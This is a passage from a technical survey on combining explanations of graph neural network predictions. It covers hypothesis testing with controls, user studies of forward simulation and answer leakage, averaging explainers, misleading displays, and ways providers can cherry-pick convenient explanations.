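Users should write down the expected result before they change anything. Suppose that a node lies close to the boundary between two classes, and removing any one of its four links has a 30% chance of changing its class for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. If these chances are independent, a user who tries removing each link in turn has about a 76% chance of finding at least one that seems to confirm the hypothesis. The same can happen if the user tries both deletion and silencing and reports only the one that supports the hypothesis.

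A control change should resemble the main change in everything except the property being tested. For node 1536, removing the link to the correctly classified neighbour would be a good control, especially if that neighbour has about as many links as node 2580. The user should restore the graph before making the control change, or its result will also depend on the first change. The control also helps because edited graphs may look unlike the training data. If both changes make the graph equally unusual, a difference between their effects must have another cause.

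One node is still not enough, because even if GNNExplainer had clearly ranked one of node 1536's links first and that link had turned out to matter most, a random choice would have had a one in four chance of picking it. A better experiment would use every misclassified Cora paper that has both a correctly classified and a misclassified neighbour. For each paper, the user would remove a link to one neighbour of each kind, in separate runs. Suppose that in 40 papers only one of the two removals corrects the prediction. If the neighbours' errors made no difference, we would expect about 20 papers on each side. A split of at least 30 to 10 in favour of removing misclassified neighbours would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time. The true figure would be somewhat higher because papers in a citation graph share neighbours and so aren't independent. This experiment would also test the GCN's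 behaviour across many papers rather than on just one.

Finally, agreement between explainers is useful evidence only if they can fail independently. If two explainers are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong for only 4% of predictions. If they always fail on the same predictions, both will be wrong for 20%, and the second explainer adds no evidence. Singh and Mukherjea suggest that users can be more confident when GNNExplainer agrees with a GAT's attention weights. But GNNExplainer's mask acts on messages that the attention weights have already scaled. A link with almost no attention has little effect whatever its mask value, so the penalty on large masks pushes that value down. Some agreement is therefore built in. SCALE's two students are more independent, but this is because each may differ from the GNN in its own way, which is itself a possible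 source of error. Running the original GNN on a changed graph doesn't rely on any explainer, so it can reveal an error that all of them share.

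## Do people understand a model better with several explanations?

Researchers have to study users to find out whether explanations helped them understand a GNN. Running the GNN on a changed graph can show whether a hypothesis about the model is right, but it doesn't measure people's understanding. One way to measure it is forward simulation, in which people guess what the model predicts. Many studies instead ask people how clear or convincing they find an explanation. These ratings can be misleading, because people may like an explanation without learning anything from it.

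### Guessing what a GNN predicts

The user study of SCALE, the method behind INGREX, was a game in which players guessed the class a GNN had predicted for a paper. Bui chose Cora papers near the boundary between classes and showed each one among its neighbours, which were coloured by their own predicted classes. The player who matched the GNN most often won a $30 coupon. The first of the four rounds gave no explanation, and the next three used GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SCALE, in that order. Bui accepted the first 33 entries in each round, for a total of 132 entries from 41 people.

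Without an explanation, accuracy varied widely. Average accuracy was nearly the same with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, and both confused some players because many edges had identical values. Players did best with SCALE. They added up the neighbours' weights for each colour and usually chose the colour with the highest total. If a paper had one blue neighbour with a weight of 0.38 and two red ones with weights of 0.36 and 0.26, they would choose red.

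This rule works on Cora because linked papers usually belong to the same class, but it would fail on the toy graph. The network puts A, B and C in "Theory", so a player would put paper T there too, but T belongs to "Neural Networks" because of the words in those three papers. Players who scored highly had therefore found a useful rule of thumb, but they may not have known why the GNN made its predictions. The SCALE round also came last, so if each player entered a round only once, at least 25 of its 33 players had already practised.

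The game compared single structural explanations, so it provides no direct evidence about combinations. But afterwards, several players asked to see how much the node features had contributed. Some also suggested that putting different information on the same page would reduce mental load.

Bui's two studies of CONG, the model that classifies a graph by matching part of it to stored examples, do include a combination of explanations. In the first, 21 people with a background in machine learning competed for a $20 voucher by guessing the model's predictions for four sets of ten graphs. For one set, they saw only the subgraph CONG selected. For the other three, they also saw stored examples with scores, and CONG chose the examples differently for each set. The examples and scores clearly improved their guesses, while the subgraph alone did little to improve their accuracy or confidence.

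The second study left out the total score for each class. Its 20 participants saw a subgraph from PGExplainer, a subgraph from CONG, or CONG's subgraph with examples and their individual scores. Guesses were again best with the combination, but accuracy was markedly lower than in the first study.

### When an explanation gives away the answer

The lower accuracy matters because CONG predicts the class with the highest total. If the display shows 0.8 for "mutagenic" and 0.2 for "harmless", anyone can guess the prediction without looking at the molecule. This is answer leakage, since the explanation contains the answer participants are supposed to work out. Part of the gain in the first study may therefore come from participants reading off the answer. In support of this, Bui observed that one type of example sometimes confused participants because the class totals were nearly equal.

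Even without the totals, participants can add up the scores themselves if they can still see that the examples scoring 0.5 and 0.3 are mutagenic. Bui mentions "invisible labels" in the chart for the second study but only hidden totals in the description, so it is unclear whether the labels were hidden too. The drop in accuracy also doesn't measure leakage exactly, since the two studies had different participants and compared different explanations.

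Neither study tested examples without a subgraph, so we can't tell whether the combination was better than examples alone. Bui acknowledges that the competition may have encouraged people to try to beat one another rather than give authentic predictions. The participants may also differ from the intended users, and people don't normally use AI systems in a contest.

Feature scores can leak answers too. T's word scores of 1.5 and −0.75 add up to 0.75, which is above the cut-off of 0.3, so a participant who knows the cut-off can calculate the class. The same problem can affect any method whose scores add up to the model's output, including integrated gradients and Shapley values.

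Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two tests of whether explanations help people predict a model's output. In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then guessed its predictions for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and guessed again. The new cases never came with explanations, so any improvement had to come from what participants had learned. In the counterfactual test, participants saw the explanation for one case and guessed what the model would predict for an edited version of it. Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases by whether the model was right, so that participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true label.

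Their models classified film reviews and income records, not graphs, but the study tested a combination of four very different explanations. Thirty-two students made more than 2,100 guesses. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with statistically significant results in bold. The film and income columns split the guesses by dataset, and the last two columns split the same guesses by test.

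| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Rule | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Similar case with feature scores | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Steps that flip the prediction | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Participants rated the combination among the best explanations, but it did not clearly help them predict the model's output. The estimates for the combination have margins of error of about 9 to 11 points, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The evidence for the single explanations is also weak, since only two of 20 comparisons looked significant and we would expect about one to do so by chance.

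### Combinations in two games

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports more support for combining explanations. In the study, 124 people without AI training watched an AI agent play a strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, they guessed which of four areas the agent would attack, then saw the explanation. One group saw heat maps of what the agent responded to, another saw bars showing the gains and losses it expected, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

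Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither. However, Anderson and colleagues do not report that it scored significantly higher than the group with the bars alone, the comparison that would show whether adding the heat maps helped.

The descriptions suggest that people learned different things from the two explanations. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen the heat maps. Two of the four groups saw each kind of explanation, so we would expect about half in both cases if the explanations made no difference. The result for the bars is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the result for the heat maps could easily be.

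Seeing both heat maps and bars did not help people predict the agent's decisions. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. Some participants tried to take everything they had seen into account, while people without explanations used simpler reasoning that happened to be right. Using both explanations also added more time than the sum of what heat maps and bars each added alone. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, and the other three groups combined did so 10 times.

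In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) reanalysed these guesses, giving partial credit for near misses, and again found no significant difference between the groups. They also ran a new experiment in which 86 people predicted an agent's moves in a game similar to noughts and crosses, played on a 36-square board. Participants saw none, one, two or all three of the available displays.

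The only significant difference was on the first of four predictions, where people who saw one pair of displays made worse guesses. The agent ranked their guesses about 15 places below its own choice on average, compared with about 11 for people who saw no display. This is weak evidence of harm, since each group had only about 11 people. All three displays showed the agent's scores for the squares, arranged by time, position or rank, so the experiment tested whether repeating information helps, whereas a subgraph and a list of words give users different information.

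More recent experiments also did not test whether people benefit from seeing several kinds of explanation together. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict a model's decisions and choose changes that would reverse them. Feature weights helped most with data on wine quality, and rules helped most with data on mushrooms, which supports matching the explanation to the data. Another group received both kinds, but alternately rather than together.

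*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) describes a more direct comparison, in which 20 people viewed three explanations either one after another or together. However, the study aimed to measure usability and satisfaction, and each group had only five novices and five experts.

### Adding a written story

In *GraphXAIN*, Cedro and Martens (2024) use a language model to turn a subgraph and feature scores into a story. GNNExplainer first produces both for a prediction. They then keep the seven most important features and limit the subgraph to seven nodes. They give these to GPT-4o with a description of the data, the nodes' features and the GNN's prediction, and instruct it to write a narrative that connects the features and neighbours as causes and effects, rather than just listing them.

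One of their GNNs predicts whether a basketball player earns more than the median salary, using 42 features and the players' connections on Twitter. The narrative for one player focuses on his position as a small forward and adds that players in this position "often command higher salaries". GNNExplainer's feature scores don't indicate whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, so the language model probably took this reason from its general knowledge.

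The same narrative leaves out the feature with the highest score, which was about a different position, power forward-center. Readers could notice this only if they also saw the feature scores. That is a good reason to show the scores with the narrative, although Cedro and Martens did not test whether people notice such problems.

In one study, 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners evaluated explanations of predictions about basketball players and films. Each participant saw GNNExplainer's output, the narrative, and both together, in random order. They rated their agreement with eight statements on a scale of 1 to 5.

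| Topic of the statement | Subgraph and features | Narrative alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Increased trust | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Gave insight | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Satisfying | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Confidence in the prediction | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Convincing | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Suitable for telling others | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Likely to use it | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

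The full combination scored significantly higher than the subgraph and features on all eight statements. It scored significantly higher than the narrative alone on only one, which was about telling others about a prediction. Its average was slightly higher than the narrative's on the other seven, so a larger study might find more differences.

The eight ratings are opinions, as in the ten-person study of multi-objective explanations, and no one had to guess what the GNN would predict. A persuasive story could raise all eight even if it misrepresented the GNN, and greater trust would be harmful if the prediction were wrong. Cedro and Martens themselves warn that language models may be more likely to hallucinate when working with graphs.

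*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports a similar result from people who rated charts for models of images, text and tables. Adding text written by a language model raised perceived understanding for all seven types of chart, with average increases of 0.19 to 0.53. Perceived trust also rose.

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) measured performance in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* and found no such advantage for text. They asked 213 people to adjust a virtual egg cooker with the help of an optimisation program. Participants saw the program's explanation as a chart, a list of rules or a written text, with essentially the same information in each. All three formats helped them succeed more often and in fewer attempts, with similar effects. The high ratings for GraphXAIN may therefore reflect a preference for stories, or the extra information that the language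 model added.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether people's ratings match their performance. They simulated an AI that classified time series, so they knew which part of each series determined its class. Their 200 participants saw highlighted regions that overlapped this part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants guessed the AI's decisions in 20 more. Their ratings were related to their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. Users of real GNNs rarely know whether an explanation is fully correct, so high ratings are poor evidence that they understand the model. Accurate guesses are also imperfect evidence of understanding, because some participants guessed accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

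### Over-reliance and mental load

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and others with more than 1,500 people. Those who saw an explanation for each of the model's recommendations were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong, which is known as over-reliance. They did not perform significantly better than people who saw only the model's confidence.

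It is unclear which kind of explanation most increases over-reliance on AI. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites two experiments with different results. In an income-prediction experiment, feature explanations tended to increase over-reliance when the AI was wrong. In a stock-trading experiment, people over-relied more on a confident but wrong AI when they saw examples than when they saw features or rules.

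Combining structural and example-based explanations could make a wrong prediction more convincing. For node 1536, the misclassified Cora paper, both the neighbours and the most similar papers would probably seem to support the wrong class. A user might mistake this for independent confirmation, although both explanations rely on the same embeddings. None of the user studies of SCALE, CONG or GraphXAIN measured over-reliance.

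More explanations also take more effort to read. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports a 100-person study by Narayanan and others, in which longer explanations, repeated variables and additional concepts slowed people down and made them less satisfied. This fits the extra time and timeouts that Anderson and colleagues observed. Chakraborty and colleagues found no increase in mental load, but their participants saw only one explanation at a time. Having everything on one page, as some SCALE players wanted, may still be easier than switching between pages, even if it takes more effort than reading a single explanation.

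Subgraphs may be especially demanding for readers. Habibi and colleagues point out that the same subgraph can look quite different depending on how it is drawn, which makes two explanations hard to compare. A display that shows similar graphs alongside a highlighted one requires this kind of comparison.

### What domain experts asked for

Habibi and colleagues also describe a study of DrugExplorer, a tool for finding new uses for existing drugs. It explains a GNN's predictions as paths through a network of known facts. Experts can filter and group the paths, and compare them at different levels of detail. The experts who tested it wanted more specific information and found that the simplified explanations did not match how they usually reason. They seem to have needed a more detailed structural explanation, and adding word scores or similar cases might not have met that need.

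User studies in medicine already combine kinds of explanation fairly often. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counts 58 studies that showed feature importance, 36 of which used no other kind of explanation. Fourteen studies used examples, and half of those also showed feature importance. These counts don't measure whether the combinations helped users understand more.

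### An experiment that could decide the matter

A better experiment would show every participant the same predictions from the same GNN and vary only the explanations. The GNN should be simple enough, like the toy network, for researchers to work out exactly why it made each prediction. The papers could contain invented words, so participants couldn't rely on what they already know about the subjects.

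An experiment can test every combination of structural, feature and example-based explanations with eight groups, including one that sees no explanation. A ninth group should see a single joint explanation that scores every word in every neighbouring paper. Without this group, the experiment could show that a combination is better than its parts, but not that it is better than one well-designed explanation.

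To prevent leakage, participants would study explained cases and then answer questions about new cases without explanations, as in the forward test by Hase and Bansal. Some questions should be about what happens if a link disappears or a neighbour's words change, because participants can often guess a class without knowing the reason for it. Before recruiting participants, the researchers should try simple rules on the questions, such as choosing the most common class among the neighbours. If a rule gets most answers right, those questions can't show whether people understand the GNN.

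The researchers should make some explanations wrong, for example by replacing the word scores with those of another paper in a quarter of the cases that participants study. People who also see the correct links and examples might notice the conflict or become confused. The errors need to be large enough to have an effect. Baer and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the overlap was 70% instead of 100%, but their comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

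To measure over-reliance, researchers should include a separate task in which participants decide whether to accept predictions, some of them wrong. Researchers should also record how long participants take and how much effort they report.

The experiment would have to be much larger than existing GNN studies. Suppose accuracy within each group has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The researchers would need about 36 people per group, or 324 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a 5-point difference, they would need about 142 per group, or nearly 1,300 in total.

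Combining explanations adds value only if people understand the model better with the full combination than with either the best single kind or the joint explanation. A comparison with no explanation would show only whether explanations help at all. If the full combination did better only when every explanation was correct, its practical value would depend on how often the explainers are wrong.

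## Putting several explanations into one view without misleading

Individually correct explanations can still mislead people when a display combines them badly. A display can show explanations side by side in separate panels or overlay them on one drawing, for example by using line width for edge scores and node colour for feature scores. It can also merge them into one score per edge or one piece of text.

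Side-by-side panels keep every result, but readers have to work out whether two panels answer the same question. An overlay also makes it harder to see where each result came from. For instance, SCALE's link weights and word scores come from two different student models, but on one drawing they would look like a single explanation of the GNN. Merging the results hides the most, because readers can no longer recover the original results or see that they conflicted.

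### The case for merging

Despite this loss, merging can make explanations more accurate. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, average the results of several explainers and prove a simple result about the error. Suppose a true explanation $\hat E$ exists, explainer $j$ returns $E_j$, and $\bar E$ is the average over $J$ explainers. Then

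$$\frac1J\sum_{j}\|E_j-\hat E\|^2=\|\bar E-\hat E\|^2+\frac1J\sum_{j}\|E_j-\bar E\|^2$$

We can derive this by writing each error $E_j-\hat E$ as $(E_j-\bar E)+(\bar E-\hat E)$ and squaring it. The cross terms cancel in the sum because deviations from an average sum to zero. The left side is the typical error of a single explainer. The error of the average is smaller by exactly the last term, which measures how much the explainers differ.

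Averaging the explainers' scores gives a lower squared error than the explainers have on average, but the best explainer may still do better. Suppose an edge's true score is 1, and two explainers give it 1.0 and 0.4. Their squared errors are 0 and 0.36, which average 0.18. The merged score of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09, which is half that average but higher than the first explainer's error of 0.

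The proof does not require the explainers' errors to be independent, but independence affects how much averaging helps. If the errors have mean zero, equal variance $\sigma^2$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance of the merged error across $J$ explainers is $\sigma^2\big(\rho+(1-\rho)/J\big)$. With five explainers, averaging removes 80% of the variance if the errors are uncorrelated, but only 16% if their correlation is 0.8.

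Rieger and Hansen tested averaging explanations on five networks that classify photographs. They split each image into segments and replaced the segments with neutral content, starting with those a method ranked most important. A method scored well if the network's output fell early. The table compares the average of five gradient-based explainers with the best single method for each network.

| Network | Best single method | Average of five |
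|---|---|---|
| Inception | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 |
| ResNet101 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 |
| ResNet50 | 80.9 (guided backpropagation) | 80.9 |
| VGG19 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 |
| Xception | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 |

Averaging did best on four of the five networks and tied for best on the fifth. Most of the gains were small, but the best single method varied between networks, so averaging also meant that the user didn't have to guess which one to trust.

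Averaged explanations are also harder to attack. In *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020), the attacker changes an image in ways people would not notice, so that the network's output stays the same but the explanation resembles that of a different image. Over 100 images, the average of three explainers resisted this better than any single explainer tested, even when the attacker knew which explainers were averaged. An attack on one explainer also transferred poorly to another. However, the attacker could not change the network itself. Rieger and Hansen cite earlier work in which attackers who could change the network fooled every explainer tested. A company that wants to hide how its own model works would usually be able to change it.

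These experiments used images, but merging has also shown some promise on graphs. RankFusion, the merged ranking from the malware study by Shokouhinejad and colleagues, modestly improved on the better of its two explainers. Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Attention-Guided Stacked Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection*, merge across networks instead. They train a GCN, a GAT and a GIN, and a further small network combines the three predictions and gives each GNN a weight $\alpha_i$. They apply the same explainer to each GNN, divide its edge scores by their sum to get $\tilde\beta_{i,k}$, and compute a merged score for edge $k$:

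$$\beta_k=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\tilde\beta_{i,k}$$

The merged explanations had a lower (better) Fidelity− than those for the separate GNNs and a similar Fidelity+. But this comparison changes both the explanation and the model. The combined model was also more robust to fake edges than the separate GNNs. With 30% more edges, its accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 3.3 to 4.5 for the separate GNNs. A more robust model might keep its prediction on a reduced graph even if the explanation were no better. To check this, the team could have explained the combined model directly and compared the scores with those of the merged explanations.

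Counterfactual explanations are harder to merge because each one is a set of changes that work together. Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and Stilo (2022) have studied ensembles of them. Simple voting fails in the toy graph. Suppose three explainers each return a correct pair of deletions that changes paper T's class: A and B, A and C, and B and C. Each link appears in two of the three pairs, so a majority vote deletes all three links, one more than necessary. A unanimous vote deletes none, so T keeps its class. Choosing one of the original pairs would work better than merging them.

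### Three edges and two different winners

Averaging can also fail because the explainers' scores are in different units. Suppose one explainer gives each of three edges a probability of belonging to the explanation, and another gives each edge a share from a random walk. The table shows several reasonable ways to merge the two lists.

| | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Edge 3 | Top edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
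| Selection probability | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 1 and 2 |
| Random-walk share | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Plain average | 0.42 | 0.395 | 0.515 | 3 |
| Average after rescaling each list to run from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average after dividing each list by its sum | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2 | 1 |

Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 turns the probabilities into 1, 1 and 0, and the shares into 0.2, 0 and 1. A gap of 0.01 between probabilities now counts as much as a gap of 0.25 between shares. The merged scores are also unstable. If the third probability were 0.75 instead of 0.73, they would be 0.1, 0 and 1, putting the third edge far ahead. Rerunning an explainer with a different random start could easily produce such a change. Ranks have a similar problem because they show the order of two edges but not how close their scores were.

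Rescaling the two lists would not fix this, because they measure different things. All three selection probabilities can be high at once, but random-walk shares must add up to 1 over all the nodes the walk can visit, so most are low. Averaging a selection probability with a random-walk share therefore gives a number that is neither a probability nor a share.

Rieger and Hansen's proof assumes that all the explainers approximate one true explanation. This assumption fails when the explainers answer different questions. In the molecule with two interchangeable NO₂ groups, an explainer that looks for a sufficient subgraph could return just one group, giving the groups scores of 1 and 0. An explainer that looks for a necessary subgraph would return both, with scores of 1 and 1. Both explanations are correct, but averaging them gives scores of 1 and 0.5, so one group appears to matter twice as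 much as the other, although the network treats them identically.

As with joint objectives, someone also has to choose the weights, here one for each explainer. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) merges scores from the explainers SHAP and LIME as part of a fairness measure and lets the user set the weights. With the rescaled edge scores above, the first edge ranks highest if the selection probabilities have a weight of 0.5, but the third does if that weight is 0.4.

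### Agreement that looks like confirmation

Two explainers may highlight the same edge because they compute nearly the same thing, as GNNExplainer and edge gradients can in simple networks. Readers who see both will probably still trust the result more. In the toy graph, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline and gradients multiplied by the input give the same word scores, so two panels with these scores would show one calculation twice. Near-duplicates also distort an average. If four of five explainers use similar gradient methods, the average mostly reflects those methods, and the one explainer that could have revealed a shared error has little influence.

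Developers can train a model so that its explainers agree. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, added a term to the training objective that rewards agreement between plain gradients and integrated gradients. They measured how often pairs of explainers ranked two features in the same order. On housing data, this rose from 87% to 96% for the two explainers used in training, and from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME, which training had not used.

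The new agreement may be genuine. Schwarzschild and colleagues expected training to make the network behave more like a linear model, and explanations of simpler models tend to differ less. However, they note that more agreement alone does not make a model more interpretable, and the training reduced accuracy somewhat. Agreement therefore depends partly on how the developers trained the network, and a reader cannot tell from the panels whether they trained it to increase agreement.

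### Colours, cut-offs and maps

In an overlay, readers can easily mistake a colour or line width that represents one quantity for information about another. Habibi and colleagues designed a virtual-reality view of a GNN that predicts hardship scores for Chicago neighbourhoods. It keeps the prediction and the explanation separate by colouring each edge according to the selected neighbourhood's hardship score and setting its thickness and transparency according to GNNExplainer's weight. These weights have no sign, so they don't indicate whether a link raised or lowered the predicted hardship. But a reader who sees a thick edge in the colour for severe hardship may conclude that the link raised it. Using both thickness and transparency for the same weight may also make small differences look larger.

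Using line width for two different quantities would be worse. If the probabilities and shares of the three edges were drawn as line widths on the same scale, every line from the first explainer would be more than twice as thick as the thickest line from the random walk, which would make all the random walk's edges look unimportant.

Cut-offs hide how close the scores were. A display that keeps only the two highest probabilities would show the first two edges, at 0.74, and drop the third, at 0.73, so the third would appear not to matter. The figures in the malware study that introduced RankFusion highlight only the top 5% of edges for each explainer. Two such figures could look very different even if each explainer ranked the other's highlighted edges just below the cut-off.

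Maps of embeddings have a different problem. They can distort distances, because a screen has two dimensions and an embedding may have 64. For example, the embeddings of four papers can all be exactly one unit apart in three dimensions, but not on a flat map. The best flat arrangement is a square, where papers at opposite corners are 41% further apart than papers at neighbouring corners. A reader might think that papers at neighbouring corners form groups when no groups exist. With thousands of papers and many more dimensions, the distortion can be much greater.

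If a tool computes a new layout after the user edits the graph, a node may also move on the map even if its embedding has not changed. Movement on the map is therefore weak evidence that an edit had the expected effect, so the tool should report how distances in the original embedding space changed.

### Selected examples and fluent text

The choice of examples affects how close T looks to the boundary, even when every example is a real member of the other class. If the display contrasts T with the "Theory" paper from the earlier example, whose embedding is 0.39 away, T looks fairly close to the boundary. If it instead shows a "Theory" paper at (0.2, 2.5), about 2.2 away, T looks like a very clear case.

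*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that people generalise from an explanation of one case to other, possibly unrelated cases, and may become overconfident. A display with one well-chosen example would make this more likely. Base-points raise the same issue because they are also reference cases, and readers can't interpret a word score without knowing the base-point.

Text can hide all these choices. A language model that received T's explanations might write, "The paper belongs to Neural Networks because it discusses neural methods and cites similar work." This sounds reasonable even though T does not contain the word "neural" and the network puts all three neighbours in "Theory". In GraphXAIN, the language model similarly added a reason about salaries that was not in the feature scores. Merged text is especially risky when explanations conflict, because a writer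 can hide the conflict by leaving one explanation out.

### Choosing the convenient explanation

The failures described so far can be accidental or deliberate, because whoever controls the display can choose which explanation others see. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn of the "unchecked power" that decision makers gain from explanations that highlight only some features.

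This matters more when the people involved want different things. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Developers debugging their own model have no reason to mislead themselves, and several explanations may help them. A bank that has refused a loan may prefer an explanation that the customer cannot use to challenge the decision.

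Bordt and colleagues show how much choice the bank would have among explanations. They applied four explainers to the same person and the same model, and got clearly different results. One gave the first feature a large role, while another ranked the ninth feature as the most important. On a credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. They argue that tests can rule out unreasonable explainers but cannot show which of two reasonable ones is more correct.

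*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways a provider can manipulate an explanation without changing the data or the model. The provider can switch to another explainer, change an explainer's settings, or rerun a randomised explainer until it returns an explanation that suits the provider. The paper's example is a rejected loan applicant. One algorithm suggested changing only the applicant's bank account status, another suggested only more investments, and a third changed all 14 features. Only one of the eight explanations listed changed the applicant's sex, so a bank that wanted to keep sex out of the explanation could have used any of the others.

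Some explainers let the provider list which features an explanation may change. If the list leaves out sensitive features, the explanation can never reveal discrimination based on them. Graph explainers can have the same limitation by design. CF-GNNExplainer can only delete links, so it cannot show that changing a person's own attributes would have changed the prediction.

A provider who is not allowed to switch explainers can still switch models. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) searched through models with similar accuracy for one that gave a desired explanation. For features open to this kind of manipulation, a guided search found such a model about three times as fast as random sampling. Datasets were more vulnerable when their features contained overlapping information. This may be true of many graphs. In a citation graph, for example, a paper's own words and those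 of its neighbours often point to the same class. Switching models also weakens the argument that self-explaining models leave less choice of explanation once trained, because their owner could still train many and keep the one with the most convenient explanations.

### Why auditors may not notice

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give a precise definition of this behaviour. For a case $x$, the available explanations are

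$$\mathcal E(x)=\{A_f(x)\mid f\in\mathcal F,\ A\in\mathcal A\}$$

where $\mathcal F$ contains the models and $\mathcal A$ the explanation methods that the provider considered. The provider ranks these explanations by some criterion, such as the fewest changed features. An explanation is cherry-picked if the provider shows it although it does not rank first.

But the provider can choose the criterion after seeing the explanations. In one example, a bank rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. If the criterion is the fewest changes, the best explanation is that she would have got the loan as a man earning €28,000. To avoid mentioning gender, the bank can claim that it ranks explanations by distance, after rescaling income and age to run from 0 to 1. The best explanation is then that she would have got the loan at age 31 with a permanent job and an income of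 €26,000. Its distance is 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the one that mentions gender. The rescaling would look like a technical detail, but the same kind of rescaling changed which of the three edges ranked first.

Hinns and colleagues also ran the test on census data. The provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that changed sex, marital status or relationship. An auditor with the complete code found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but a check of 100 cases found eight violations. When the provider instead claimed to minimise distance, ten cases were enough to expose the deception, because ties between explanations were much rarer.

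Random variation between runs also makes manipulation harder to detect. In 25 of 100 comparisons between runs, the explanations that avoided sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted ones, so an auditor could not assume that manipulated explanations would look worse. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend reproducible and standardised procedures rather than relying on auditors to detect manipulation afterwards.

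Their experiments used tables, but explanations of graphs also have many ties. Any two of T's links are sufficient for its class, so a provider who did not want to draw attention to paper A could show only the links to B and C. That explanation ties for first place, so it would not count as cherry-picked under the definition unless the provider had announced a rule for breaking ties.

A combined display can make it harder or easier for a provider to select explanations that suit it. If the provider must always show the same three panels, a convenient explanation in one panel may conflict with another panel. But if the provider can choose from four explainers for each panel, there are 64 possible displays, and the most convenient one will look like agreement between three methods.

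### Rules for a combined display

These failures suggest rules for designers. A display should state the question beside each answer, because readers cannot otherwise tell whether two answers conflict. For paper T, it might look like this:

| Question | Answer | What the reader also needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Which links are enough to keep the class? | Any two of A, B and C | Three answers tie |
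| How many links must go to change the class? | Two | Any two will do |
| How much did each word contribute? | "neural" +1.5, "proof" −0.75 | Compared with papers that contain neither word; "neural" comes only from A, B and C |
| Which training papers are closest? | "Neural Networks": 0.11 away; "Theory": 0.39 away | The closest from each class, by distance between embeddings |

The table separates the scales by giving each quantity its own row and unit. A drawing should likewise not use the same colour or line width for two quantities. When several panels show the same graph, every node should stay in the same position so readers can see which links differ.

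A display should also show disagreement and near-ties. It could include every edge whose score is within the explainer's variation between runs, instead of stopping at a fixed number of edges. If the three edges' scores vary by 0.02 between runs, all three selection probabilities belong in the same group. When two explainers disagree, the display should show both results and the reference point of each.

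Designers should merge explanations only if they answer the same question, keep the original explanations available, and run the original GNN on the merged result. If the merged explanation is written as text, they can require a source for each statement. A sentence about the word "neural" could link to that word's score, and the writer would have to remove a claim about salaries if no explainer had produced it.

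If an explanation comes from a student model, the display should report how often the student and the GNN predict the same class, and whether they agree on the case being explained. If they disagree on that case, it should not present the student's explanation as the GNN's. Even a high rate of agreement is not enough to treat the two explanations as the same, as the MLP student in the toy graph showed.

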